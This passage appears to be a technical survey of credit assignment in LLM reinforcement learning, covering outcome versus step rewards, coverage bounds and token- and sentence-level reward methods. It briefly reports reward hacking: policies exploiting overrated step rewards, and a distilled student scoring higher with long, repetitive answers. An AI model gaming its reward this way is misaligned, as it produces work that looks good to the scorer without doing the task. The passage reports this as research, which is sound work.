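Reinforcement learning works well even though the final reward carries so little information. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) notes that strong gains can appear in as few as ten training steps, and proposes that the content of the information matters more than the amount. Predicting every word of a text teaches a model a great deal, but most of it is irrelevant to whether a given task succeeds, whereas the pass-or-fail label is only about success. In support, the essay points out that fine-tuning a model on its own successful answers works less well than policy gradients, even though it provides a training signal at every token.

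The essay is speculative by its own account, but the explanation implies that a few bits are enough only if the starting model is already close to the desired behaviour. They could teach a model to use skills it has, but not a language from scratch. This also explains why developers first train models on examples resembling the task. If no attempt succeeds, the labels are all 0 and provide no information.

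Scoring each token adds information only if the scores draw on something other than the final reward. An annotator who marks "62" as the mistake tells the learner something that the final 0 did not. A program that spreads the same 0 over the tokens may reduce noise, but it adds no information. He et al. ask whether the gains of published token-reward methods come from the finer granularity or simply from extra information.

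### Filling in the missing rewards from stored data

A learner with a fixed dataset can't collect more labels, so the question is how many stored trajectories it needs. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) compares two datasets of the same trajectories, one with the reward at every step and the other with only the total.

Their method estimates the missing step rewards. The learner considers a set of candidate reward functions and picks the one whose step rewards, added up along each trajectory, best match the recorded totals. It then labels every step with that function and runs any ordinary offline algorithm.

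In a game of 20 rounds, a player presses one of two buttons each round, and each button adds a fixed number of points that can differ between rounds. A dataset records the button presses and final scores of games played at random, but not the points earned in each round. The perfect game is almost certainly missing, since there are 1,048,576 possible games. But the points for each button in each round make up only 40 unknown numbers, and a few dozen final scores are enough for a learner to work out which button is better in each round.

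What makes this possible is coverage, meaning how well the stored data include the states and choices that a better policy would reach. There are two ways to measure it. Let $\mu$ be the policy that produced the data, $\pi$ the policy to be evaluated, and $d$ the probability that a policy produces a given trajectory $\tau$ or reaches a given state $s$ and takes action $a$ there, at step $h$:

$$C_{\text{traj}} = \sup_{\tau} \frac{d^{\pi}(\tau)}{d^{\mu}(\tau)}, \qquad C_{\text{sa}} = \max_{h}\, \sup_{s,a} \frac{d^{\pi}_h(s,a)}{d^{\mu}_h(s,a)}$$

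Low values mean good coverage. In the button game, the state is the round number. A perfect player presses the right button with probability 1, and the random player with probability 1/2, so the state-action coefficient $C_{\text{sa}}$ is 2. The trajectory coefficient $C_{\text{traj}}$ is 1,048,576.

Researchers had assumed that learning from totals would depend on the large coefficient. Jia and colleagues prove that it depends on the small one. With $n$ trajectories, returns between 0 and 1 and a finite set $\mathcal{R}$ of candidate reward functions that includes the true one, the error in the estimated value of a policy is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most of the order of

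$$H^{3/2} \sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{sa}} \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $H$ is the horizon, the number of decisions in a trajectory. The disadvantage of seeing only total rewards is therefore polynomial in $H$, not exponential.

This is surprising, because errors in the estimated step rewards could cancel. A function that gives one point too many early on and one too few later still gets the total right. The proof relies on different histories passing through the same state. Suppose routes A and B both lead to a crossroads, from which routes C and D lead on, and the data include all four combinations. If the errors cancel on A–C, A–D, B–C and B–D, then A and B must have the same error and C and D must have the opposite one, so the errors don't change which route looks better at either stage.

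Jia and colleagues conclude that any gap in practice between training with step rewards and training with final rewards probably comes from the algorithms, not from a basic shortage of information.

### The price in extra trajectories

A polynomial number of trajectories can still be large. In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) give an algorithm that comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy with about $H^4 C_{\text{sa}}/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories, ignoring logarithmic factors. They also prove that any algorithm needs at least on the order of $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories in the worst case, even if $C_{\text{sa}}$ is at most 2, so the power of $H$ is exact. The known lower bound for step rewards is $H^3/\varepsilon^2$, so they conclude that seeing only the total adds one factor of $H$. If the labels are comparisons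 between two trajectories, as in preference data, the leading power of $H$ in their guarantee stays the same.

Their worst case is a chain with one state per step and two actions, much like the button game but with noisy scores. A rough calculation shows where the powers come from. Suppose the label is either 0 or $H$, with the right average. Its noise is of order $H$, so we can estimate the value of one action from $n$ trajectories to within about $H/\sqrt{n}$. Errors of that size at each of $H$ steps reduce the total reward by about $H^2/\sqrt{n}$, and setting this equal to $\varepsilon$ gives $n = H^4/\varepsilon^2$.

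If each step of this chain has its own reward, the same calculation gives only $H^2/\varepsilon^2$. The $H^3$ figure for step rewards is a worst case over a wider class of problems, including ones with random transitions. The "one factor of $H$" is therefore the difference between two worst cases, and the difference on a particular problem can be larger.

The size of these numbers also depends on how rewards are scaled. Ren and Xie let every step earn up to 1, so a trajectory can earn up to $H$. A verifier usually awards at most 1 for the whole response. Dividing all rewards by $H$ turns an error of $\varepsilon$ into $\varepsilon' = \varepsilon/H$, and the bound becomes

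$$\frac{H^4}{\varepsilon^2} = \frac{H^4}{(H\varepsilon')^2} = \frac{H^2}{\varepsilon'^2}$$

The bound for step rewards becomes $H/\varepsilon'^2$ in the same way, so the ratio between them is still $H$. On this scale the result of Jia and colleagues amounts to $H^3/\varepsilon'^2$, which is worse than Ren and Xie's, although 3 looks smaller than 4. (The two settings still differ slightly. After the division, no single step can earn more than $1/H$, whereas Jia and colleagues allow one step to earn everything.)

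For an agent that makes $H = 64$ turns, and an error of $\varepsilon' = 0.1$ (10 percentage points), $H^2/\varepsilon'^2$ is about 410,000 trajectories and $H/\varepsilon'^2$ is 6,400, leaving out constants. If each of the agent's 131,000 tokens counts as a decision instead, $H^2/\varepsilon'^2$ rises to 1.7 trillion, even though the agent and its data are the same. These bounds therefore can't be used to estimate how many trajectories a real training run needs.

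### When every step has to succeed

All these results treat the return as a sum, so a trajectory with one bad step still earns something for the good ones. But in many tasks, such as writing a proof, one invalid step makes the whole attempt fail. Ren and Xie model this by multiplying the step rewards, each 0 or 1, so that a trajectory earns 1 only if every step succeeds. A learner that sees only this product may need on the order of $2^H$ trajectories, again with $C_{\text{sa}}$ at most 2.

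In the button game, a player would then win only by pressing the right button in all 20 rounds. A random player wins about once in a million games, so a dataset of 10,000 games will almost certainly contain only losses, from which the learner can infer almost nothing about any button. By their bound, the learner needs at least 262,144 games to bring its expected shortfall below 1/8. If it could see a reward in each round, a handful of games would be enough.

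The exponential arises when every step in the data is a coin flip. If the policy that generated the data gets each of the 20 steps right 90% of the time, about 12% of trajectories succeed, and the final label is informative. Here too, seeing only the final reward hurts a model much less when it is already fairly good.

### Does the result hold for text?

The saving that Jia and colleagues proved depends on different histories leading to the same state. In the token-level description of a language model this never happens, because the state contains the whole text so far. Two responses that differ in their first token never share a state again. The final state and the last token together spell out the whole response, and only one trajectory contains them. At the last step, therefore,

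$$\frac{d^{\pi}_H(s_H,a_H)}{d^{\mu}_H(s_H,a_H)} = \frac{d^{\pi}(\tau)}{d^{\mu}(\tau)}$$

The state-action coefficient can never exceed the trajectory coefficient, and this equation shows that for text it can't be smaller either, so the exponential saving disappears. Jia and colleagues acknowledge, when discussing direct preference optimisation (a method that trains on stored comparisons), that state-action coverage "essentially reduces to" trajectory coverage for token-level language models. They expect their bounds to help more in areas such as robotics, where an arm can reach the same position by many paths.

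The coefficient for text can be enormous, because it comes from the same product of token ratios that makes exact importance sampling impractical. Agents have the same problem, because even when different edits leave a code repository in the same state, the model's input still contains the history of those edits.

The lower bounds don't directly apply to text either, because their hard cases are also chains that forget earlier choices. In text, a coverage coefficient of 2 would mean that the data policy writes every response at least half as often as the better policy does, so a learner could ignore the tokens and compare whole responses. A reward for succeeding at every step is an ordinary last-step reward once the state contains the whole history. The exponential difficulty then appears in the coverage coefficient, which is $2^H$ for coin-flip data.

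Learners that gather their own data face a similar limit. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) prove in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* that final rewards are enough for such a learner if the problem has low coverability, which is the coverage that the best possible dataset would give for all policies under consideration. The number of trajectories needed then grows as $H^3/\varepsilon^2$, with returns between 0 and 1. But if those policies include every way of writing $H$ tokens, coverability is $A^H$, the same as the number of trials in the search problem. This is because any dataset must give some response a share of $1/A^H$ or less, and one of the policies always writes that response.

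### Coverage relative to what the model can tell apart

One objection is that these coefficients are too strict because they treat all strings as unrelated. By this measure, a dataset that contains "The price is 72 dollars" but never "It comes to 72 dollars" has infinitely bad coverage of the second sentence. But the gap does no harm if every reward function the learner might consider gives both sentences the same score.

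Ren and Xie mention this option, although they use the stricter definition in their own proofs. One version of the looser measure is

$$\sup_{g} \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[g(\tau)^2]}{\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[g(\tau)^2]}$$

where $g$ is the difference between two candidate reward functions. The ratio is small if any two candidates that disagree about the new policy's responses also disagree about the stored ones, so that the stored labels can decide between them.

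Labels on whole responses can be sufficient for text if the reward is simple enough. *DPO Meets PPO* assumes that a token's reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, and the learner estimates the weights from comparisons of whole responses. The error then depends on whether the stored responses vary along the features that matter to the best policy, so the exact strings don't have to recur. Under mild conditions, the error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

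A neural network has no short list of known features. If the network could give any score to any string, the looser measure would be as large as the trajectory coefficient. How far the measure falls below the coefficient depends on how the network generalises from one response to another, which has to be determined by experiment.

Learning from only the final reward can be hard even when each step's reward is simple. Chen and colleagues construct a problem with two steps and known transitions, in which each step's reward is a fairly simple function of $d$ features. A learner that sees both step rewards needs about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories. A learner that sees only their sum needs a number that grows exponentially with $d$, because the problem becomes as hard as a known search problem in which the reward is flat except near one hidden direction. The difficulty comes from adding the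 two rewards, which hides the structure that makes each one easy to learn, rather than from the length of the trajectory.

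## How can each token be given its own reward, and does it help?

Annotators rarely score single tokens, so token rewards nearly always come from a model. Some methods divide the response's existing score among its tokens. Others get scores from a source that the response-level reward didn't use, such as a stronger language model. These methods may beat their baselines only because their scores come from a better source, so a comparison is fair only if the baseline had an equally good score for the whole response and as much computation.

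### Dividing up the score of a response

A reward model is usually a language model with an extra output layer, which turns its internal state at the last token into a score. In computing that state, the model gives each earlier token an attention weight, which sets how much that token contributes. Chan and colleagues, in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use these weights to divide up the score. If $\alpha_t$ is the weight on token $t$, and the weights add up to 1, the token's reward is

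$$r_t = \alpha_t\, R(x,y)$$

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, apply the output layer after every token instead. A reward model built for whole responses will still return a number for an unfinished one, and each token's reward is the change in that number:

$$r_t = R(x, y_{\le t}) - R(x, y_{<t})$$

In an invented example, a reward model gives the pen question 0.5 before any answer, 0.8 after the correct first sentence, −0.6 after "62" and −0.7 for the finished answer. Its attention weights on the three pieces of the answer are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2.

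| Method | Correct first sentence | "62" | Rest of the answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | −0.21 | −0.35 | −0.14 | −0.7 |
| Prefix differences (RED) | +0.3 | −1.4 | −0.1 | −1.2 |

Attention weights are never negative, so when a response has a negative score, every token in it gets a negative reward, even those in the correct sentence. Prefix differences can be positive or negative, and they add up to −1.2 because the intermediate scores cancel, leaving the final score minus the score of the prompt alone.

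### Why moving reward around keeps the same goal

RED is a case of potential-based shaping, which Andrew Ng and colleagues analysed in 1999. A potential $\Phi$ is any function that assigns a number to each state. Rafailov and colleagues give the definition: shaping adds the change in potential to each reward,

$$r'_t = r_t + \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

Over a whole response, the added terms cancel except for the first and the last. If the potential is zero once the response is finished, the total reward falls by $\Phi(s_1)$, which depends only on the prompt. Every response to a prompt therefore loses the same amount, so the best policy doesn't change. In RED, the potential is the reward model's score for the text so far. Dividing the reward by attention weights leaves each response's total unchanged, so without discounting it can't change the best policy either.

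Shaping doesn't change the true advantages. The value of each state falls by its potential, and the two changes cancel:

$$r_t + \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t) + \big[V(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_{t+1})\big] - \big[V(s_t) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

So shaping can only help a trainer estimate the values, and would do nothing if the trainer already knew them exactly. Under RED, the reward still to come from token $t$ is $R(x,y) - R(x,y_{<t})$, so the score for the text so far acts as a baseline. This baseline is useful if it is close to the expected final score, which He and colleagues derived as a near-optimal baseline. RLOO and GRPO get no benefit if they add the token rewards back into one number per response, because they subtract anything that all responses to a prompt have in common.

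Li and colleagues compared RED with ordinary PPO on Nectar, a dataset of ranked answers to questions. With a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, RED raised the average reward-model score from 1.46 to 3.48. GPT-4 preferred the RED-trained model's answers to those of the model before reinforcement learning in 59.5% of cases, compared with 33.5% for PPO. Token rewards based on attention weights did worse than ordinary PPO, with a score of −0.43 and a preference rate of 28.5%. Adding RED to RLOO raised the score much less, from −0.08 to 0.25.

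This comparison is fair because RED uses the same reward model as the baseline and needs almost no extra computation. However, the gain was less clear with newer base models. With LLaMA 3, RED raised the share of wins from 38% to 44.5%, but losses also rose, from 25.5% to 31.5%. With Qwen2.5, wins rose by 5 points and losses by 6.5. In both cases, RED improved the reward model's scores without a matching gain in GPT-4's judgement.

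### The reward implied by a trained model's probabilities

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) offers another way to get token rewards from judgements of whole responses. It trains on pairs of responses in which annotators preferred one. The derivation starts from the policy that maximises the reward minus the penalty for drifting from the reference model, which has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(R(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

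Here $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$R(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big] + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for any two responses to one prompt, so it drops out when we compare them. DPO can therefore skip the separate reward model. It adjusts the language model until the difference in the brackets, called the log-ratio, is higher for preferred responses than for rejected ones. Like the drift penalty, the log-ratio splits into one number per token, called the implicit reward:

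$$r_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{dpo}}(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)}$$

If the token "62" has a probability of 30% under the reference model and 5% under the trained model, its implicit reward is −0.18 with $\beta = 0.1$.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that, for the optimal policy, the log-ratio satisfies

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} = r_t + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)$$

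where $V^*$ is the value under the optimal policy, including the penalty. This is potential-based shaping again, with $V^*$ as the potential, and the right-hand side is also the token's advantage. A perfect implicit reward would therefore include the later consequences of each token, and the learner wouldn't have to wait for the end of the response.

DPO never receives a label for a single token, but the probabilities of all complete responses determine the probability of each next token. If DPO got every response's total reward right, it would also divide that total correctly among the tokens. Real datasets contain a tiny fraction of possible responses, so the division depends on how the network generalises. Rafailov and colleagues took a summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 dollars and the job from entry-level to management. The implicit rewards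 of a 2.8-billion-parameter model changed at both errors and barely changed elsewhere. This is encouraging, but it is only one example. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) cites theoretical work suggesting that such token rewards fit the training data but often generalise poorly.

### RTO: the same total in different places

Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO), the method in *DPO Meets PPO*, first trains a DPO model and then runs PPO with its implicit rewards. Each token gets

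$$r_t = \beta_1 \log \frac{\pi_{\text{dpo}}(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} - \beta_2 \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)}$$

and the last token also gets a score from a small reward model, which keeps responses from becoming extremely long or short. The experiments used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and preference data from UltraFeedback. The results below are win rates on two chat benchmarks, adjusted for the judge's bias towards long or elaborately formatted answers.

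| Reward during PPO | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Score from an 8-billion-parameter reward model, at the end | 19.5% | 16.2% |
| RTO, at each token | 27.0% | 20.3% |
| RTO's total reward, all at the end | 21.1% | 13.1% |
| Small reward model's total, with the DPO rewards only as shaping | 27.5% | 19.2% |

The second and third rows isolate the effect of granularity, because they use the same models and the same total reward and differ only in where the reward is placed. The token-level version scored 6 to 7 points higher, and a version that gave rewards at the end of each sentence came in between. The first two rows don't isolate granularity, because RTO's total comes from different models. In the last row, the trainers subtracted the DPO total from the final token, so the response's overall score came entirely from the small reward model. This worked about as well as full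 RTO, so most of the benefit came from the shaping.

The best policy is the same in the second and third rows, so token rewards must have helped PPO get closer to it within a limited training run. This fits the finding that RTO matched PPO with about an eighth of the data. The paper estimates that the two methods needed comparable resources overall, since RTO needs an extra DPO model but uses a smaller reward model and a smaller value network. These results are for chat with one base model, and they don't rule out that a well-trained value network could have helped as much.

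### PRIME: implicit rewards from pass-or-fail labels

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, apply the same log-ratio to problems with checkable answers. Their method, PRIME, keeps a second language model $\pi_\phi$ whose log-ratio against the reference gives each token's reward:

$$r_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)}, \qquad \Pr(\text{correct}) = \sigma\Big(\sum_t r_t\Big)$$

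The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Each training round has four steps. The policy writes several answers per problem, and a verifier marks each one right or wrong. PRIME then adjusts $\pi_\phi$ so that the summed token rewards predict these marks better. Finally, it updates the policy with the advantage

$$A_t = \sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t}\,(r_k - b) + (R - b')$$

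where $R$ is the verifier's mark, and $b$ and $b'$ are averages over the other answers to the same problem. The first part credits each token with the implicit rewards from that point on, and the second is ordinary RLOO.

With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model, PRIME averaged 41.0% on seven maths and coding benchmarks after 240 steps, against 36.9% for RLOO with the verifier alone. It reached RLOO's training reward with 40% as many samples. Both methods used the same verifier, so their response-level scores were equally good. However, PRIME used more computation per step because it also runs and trains a second model as large as the policy.

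PRIME's implicit rewards change each response's total reward, so they are not pure shaping. They come from an extra model that learns from the same marks as the policy, not from an outside judge. Much like a value network, this model carries over patterns from earlier answers. Updating it during training was essential to the result, and starting it as a copy of the policy worked better than training it beforehand on additional answers.

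A weakness of the formula is that it adds up rewards over all later tokens. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that this amplifies any errors in the rewards, and that the policy can learn to exploit steps whose rewards are too high.

Wu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Guided Process Reward Optimization with Redefined Step-wise Advantage for Process Reinforcement Learning*, remove PRIME's second model and use the policy itself. For each answer, they add up the log-ratio from the first token to the current one and subtract the average at the same position in the other answers:

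$$A_t = A^{\text{GRPO}} + \sum_{k \le t} \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_k \mid s_k)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_k \mid s_k)} - \text{average at position } t$$

The paper reports 12.9% higher test accuracy than GRPO and 7.2% higher than PRIME. Its method needed 29% of GRPO's GPU hours to match GRPO, and 15% of PRIME's to match PRIME. The theoretical case for the method is weaker than these results. Rafailov and colleagues proved that any language model is the optimal policy for some reward function, but partway through training that function may not be the one the trainer wants. The added term is also the usual drift penalty with its sign reversed, so it favours answers made of tokens that training has already made more likely.

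### Labels from corrections or from another model

A more direct approach is to correct the response and compare the two versions. A person or a stronger model changes as few tokens as possible, and each token's reward follows from the edit:

$$r_t = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the correction removes or replaces } y_t \\ 0 & \text{if it keeps } y_t \end{cases}$$

For the pen answer, the editor replaces both instances of "62" with "72". This also penalises the second "62", even though it followed correctly from the first, so the choice between the two standards for carried-over errors depends on the editor's instructions. A baseline trained only on a pass-or-fail mark lacks the editor's information, so outperforming it wouldn't show that token-level scoring is better in itself.

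The main obstacle to giving each token its own reward is the money and computation required. Cui and colleagues consider human labels for every token too expensive. They say that estimating step labels automatically, by sampling continuations from each step, requires about 10 times as many generated texts. They add that correctness is sometimes the wrong criterion, since a wrong step can help by ruling out an approach.

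Extra step labels don't always help, either. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), which PRIME builds on, trained an implicit reward model on final outcomes and then added step labels from Math-Shepherd, a dataset whose labels were estimated automatically. Adding them brought no further improvement.

### A teacher that scores every token

On-policy distillation takes its token rewards from a stronger model. The student writes a response, and the teacher computes how likely it would have been to write each token at that point. In Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, the advantage is

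$$A_t = \log \pi_T(y_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher and $\pi_\theta$ the student. On average this is minus the KL divergence between them. It covers only the token that the student actually chose, which *On-policy Distillation with Verifiable Reward* (2026) describes as the most widely adopted variant. Other variants compare the whole vocabulary, or the student's most likely tokens.

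If the student gave "62" a probability of 30% and the teacher 0.1%, the advantage is −5.7. When "62" appears again in the last sentence, the student gives it 98% and the teacher 97%, so the advantage is only −0.01. Thinking Machines shows the same pattern in a question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan, which the student treated as pure arithmetic. The teacher's scores penalised the tokens that began the misguided lines of reasoning, but not the wrong final answer, because it was predictable from the text before it.

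According to figures from the Qwen team that Thinking Machines quotes, distillation brought a Qwen3 model to 74.4% on the 2024 AIME, a maths competition, using 1,800 GPU hours, while reinforcement learning raised the score from 55.0% to 67.6% using 17,920. In its own replication, Thinking Machines took an 8-billion-parameter model from 60% to 70% in about 150 steps. The lab estimates that further supervised training on the teacher's answers would have needed 9 to 30 times as much compute.

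Neither check supports using this comparison as a test of granularity. The reinforcement learning baseline received only a mark for the final answer, while the student received a stronger model's score for every token. The 1,800 hours also exclude the compute used to train the teacher. The figures show that copying a good teacher takes little compute if one already exists.

Distillation also isn't shaping, because it changes which policy is best. The student gets the highest reward by reproducing the teacher's probabilities, whether or not the teacher is right. *Reward-Aligned Reweighting for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) points out that these token scores reflect the teacher's local preference, not a verified outcome.

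In one experiment in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (Cui, Yan and colleagues, 2026), the teacher was a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning from the same starting point as the student. The student's accuracy on three years of AIME problems rose from 20.9% to 37.1%, just below the teacher's 39.3%. Distillation made correct answers more frequent, but given up to 1,024 attempts, the untrained student could already solve every problem that the trained one solved.

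In another experiment, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model served as the teacher for a 1.7-billion-parameter base model. Accuracy rose from 0.2% to 5.4%, but 99.4% of answers hit the length limit and 38% were severely repetitive. The teacher almost never generated such text itself, yet it gave the student's long, repetitive answers higher scores than better ones. This contradicts Thinking Machines' suggestion that this type of reward is "unhackable". Excluding answers that hit the limit reduced the problem and raised average accuracy by about 3 points.

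Two newer methods use the teacher more selectively. *When to Follow the Teacher* (2026) weights each of the teacher's tokens by its effect on the student's own expected reward, so a good move that the student can't follow up gets a negative weight. Direct-OPD, which *Not Every Token Is Worth Distilling* (2026) describes, compares the teacher with an earlier version of itself from before reinforcement learning:

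$$r_t = \log \frac{\pi_T(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)}$$

This reward has the same form as the DPO reward. It rewards the student for copying the changes that reinforcement learning made to the teacher, rather than habits the teacher had before.

### Gradients of the reward model

A reward model's gradients also provide information about individual tokens. The model represents each token as a list of numbers, and the gradient measures how the score would change if those numbers changed slightly. *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses these gradients to set how strongly GRPO acts on each token.

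They first convert the gradient into a direction $g_t$ in the policy's raw output scores, the direction in which the predicted reward rises fastest. The direction $k_t$ makes the sampled token more likely. Their product $d_t = g_t \cdot k_t$ is positive if making that token more likely should increase the reward. The method, DATC, then spreads the response's advantage $A$ over its $T$ tokens:

$$\tilde A_t = A \cdot T \cdot \mathrm{softmax}_t\!\left(\frac{A\, d_t}{\tau}\right)$$

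The softmax turns the values into positive shares that add up to 1, and $\tau$ controls how unequal they are. In a failed answer, the update most strongly lowers the probability of the tokens whose removal should help most. Every token keeps the sign of $A$, so the correct first sentence would still lose probability, but less than those tokens.

Hu and colleagues compared DATC with GRPO on UltraFeedback prompts. Raw AlpacaEval win rates were as follows:

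| Starting model | GRPO | DATC |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, base | 37.4% | 49.6% |
| Qwen3-14B, instruction-tuned | 72.8% | 73.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 9.7% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 21.6% | 27.1% |

This is one of the fairest comparisons available because both methods used the same frozen reward model and the same number of responses, and DATC used only 5.7% to 9.1% more GPU time. The gain for the instruction-tuned Qwen model is smaller than the standard deviation between training runs (1.6 points), so the clearest benefits are in the other three. The shaping theorem doesn't apply because DATC multiplies advantages instead of adding a difference of potentials. Hu and colleagues prove an improvement only in a simplified model of small updates.

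They also tested RED on the Qwen3 base model, where its win rate was 13.2%, far below GRPO's 37.4%. P2T, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing a token, had a win rate of 36.4%, about the same as GRPO's. The original RED experiments used PPO and different models, which could explain the contradiction. Another possible cause is that a reward model trained on finished responses may score unfinished ones unreliably.

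### Can a single token be good or bad?

One objection to all these methods is that most tokens have no meaning that anyone could judge. In "At 2 dollars each that is 62 dollars", a reader can object to "62", but a score for "that" or "is" seems arbitrary. A tokenizer may also split a word or number into fragments. On this view, token rewards are mostly noise, and it makes more sense to score a larger unit, such as a sentence.

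But a token's advantage depends on how the token changes the expected reward, whatever it means by itself. A word such as "so" may look harmless and still commit the model to a bad line of reasoning, as the openings did in the frying-pan example. A human annotator would struggle to estimate the change in expected reward, but training could still use a model's estimate if it were accurate enough.

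Two experiments test whether the estimates are accurate enough to improve training. Hu and colleagues shuffled DATC's weights among the tokens of each response. The AlpacaEval win rate fell from 49.6% to 32.6%, below plain GRPO, so the original weights did reflect something specific to each position. Li and colleagues added random noise to RED's token rewards, with the same spread as the rewards themselves, and adjusted the last token's reward to preserve the total. Training still beat PPO with a single final reward. Token rewards can apparently be quite inaccurate and still help, as long as the errors average out and don't change the response's total.

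## How does scoring sentence by sentence work, and does it do better?

A sentence is usually long enough for a reader to judge, and most responses contain several. But preference datasets normally record only which of two whole responses people preferred, so a sentence-level reward model must learn to score sentences from those labels. For reasoning problems, developers have more often collected labels for individual steps.

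### Sentence scores from preferences between responses

In *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025) first split each response into sentences. They use SaT, a neural network that predicts where sentences end, because full stops also appear in decimals and code. They then insert a special marker after each sentence, and the reward model outputs a score at each marker.

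That score covers all the text so far. The reward for sentence $c_i$ is therefore the change it makes:

$$\hat r(c_i) = r(x, c_1, \dots, c_i) - r(x, c_1, \dots, c_{i-1})$$

Suppose the model scores a prompt at 0.2, and the score moves to 0.9, 0.4 and 1.1 after the three sentences of an answer. The sentence rewards are 0.7, −0.5 and 0.7. To train on preference pairs, Qiu and colleagues combine them into a score for the response, using positive weights $w_i$ that add up to 1:

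$$R(x,y) = \sum_i w_i\, \hat r(c_i), \qquad \Pr(y \text{ preferred to } y') = \sigma\big(R(x,y) - R(x,y')\big)$$

Equal weights would defeat the purpose of scoring each sentence. With weights of 1/3, the score is (0.7 − 0.5 + 0.7)/3 = 0.3, which is also (1.1 − 0.2)/3. The two middle scores cancel, so the training labels would not constrain them, and the model would be a response-level model whose score is divided by the number of sentences. With weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the score is 0.14 − 0.25 + 0.21 = 0.10, and the middle scores no longer cancel.

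The model learns the weights through an attention mechanism, which compares its representation of the full response with its representation of the text up to each sentence. The closer the match, the more weight the sentence gets.

During reinforcement learning, the last token of each sentence receives that sentence's weighted reward. A token's advantage is the sum of the rewards for its own sentence and all later ones, minus the usual drift penalty. Without the penalty, the advantage is 0.10 for tokens in the first sentence, −0.04 for those in the second and 0.21 for those in the third. A response-level reward would give every token 0.10.

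### A problem with the weights

Dropping the rewards of earlier sentences is normally safe because they are already fixed and act only as a baseline. But here the weights depend on the finished response, so the first sentence's weighted reward isn't fixed until the last sentence is complete.

Suppose the model had written a different third sentence, also with a reward of 0.7, and the weights were now 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. The response would score 0.35 − 0.10 + 0.21 = 0.46 instead of 0.10. The third sentence caused the whole improvement, but its tokens get 0.21 either way. The update is therefore a biased estimate of the gradient of the response score.

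Giving every token the full response score would remove this bias but bring back the noise from other sentences. Qiu and colleagues trained a policy this way with the same reward model. The policy trained on sentence rewards won 55.8% of comparisons against it on AlpacaEval, or 53.4% after adjusting for length, and reached a higher response score in the same amount of training. The bias apparently did less harm than the noise, at least in this experiment.

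### Ordinary reward models can't score half a response

Taking the differences from an ordinary reward model, without any special training, is simpler but worked badly. The sentence-level method won 76.5% of comparisons against a policy trained this way, but only 58.5% against one trained with a plain response-level reward. Unweighted differences are a form of potential-based shaping, which doesn't change which policy is best, so the likely cause is noise in the scores for unfinished text.

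*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) measured how unreliable reward models' scores are for unfinished responses. Ordinary reward models of seven sizes and types picked the better of two finished responses 84% to 94% of the time, but when given only the first half of each response, they were right 48% to 60% of the time, which is close to guessing. The standard training loss uses only the score at the last token, so it doesn't train the model to give sensible scores earlier. This makes it more likely that unreliable scores caused RED's poor results in the tests by Hu and colleagues.

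Nikulkov's remedy adds two penalties to the loss. One pulls each intermediate score towards the final score, and the other pulls it towards the score at the next token:

$$\sum_{k<T} \big(r(x,y_{\le k}) - R(x,y)\big)^2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{k<T} \big(r(x,y_{\le k}) - r(x,y_{\le k+1})\big)^2$$

In both cases the second term in the bracket is a fixed target. The first penalty is smallest when each intermediate score equals the average final score of responses with the same beginning, which makes the reward model a value function too. For a 32-billion-parameter model, accuracy on the first halves of responses rose from 60.1% to 88.9%, and accuracy on finished responses did not fall. The first half therefore contained information that the ordinary model had not learned to use.

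### Cutting text where it becomes unpredictable

A sentence can contain several separate choices. Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, use smaller segments and let a language model decide where to cut. They calculate the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, a measure of how uncertain the model is:

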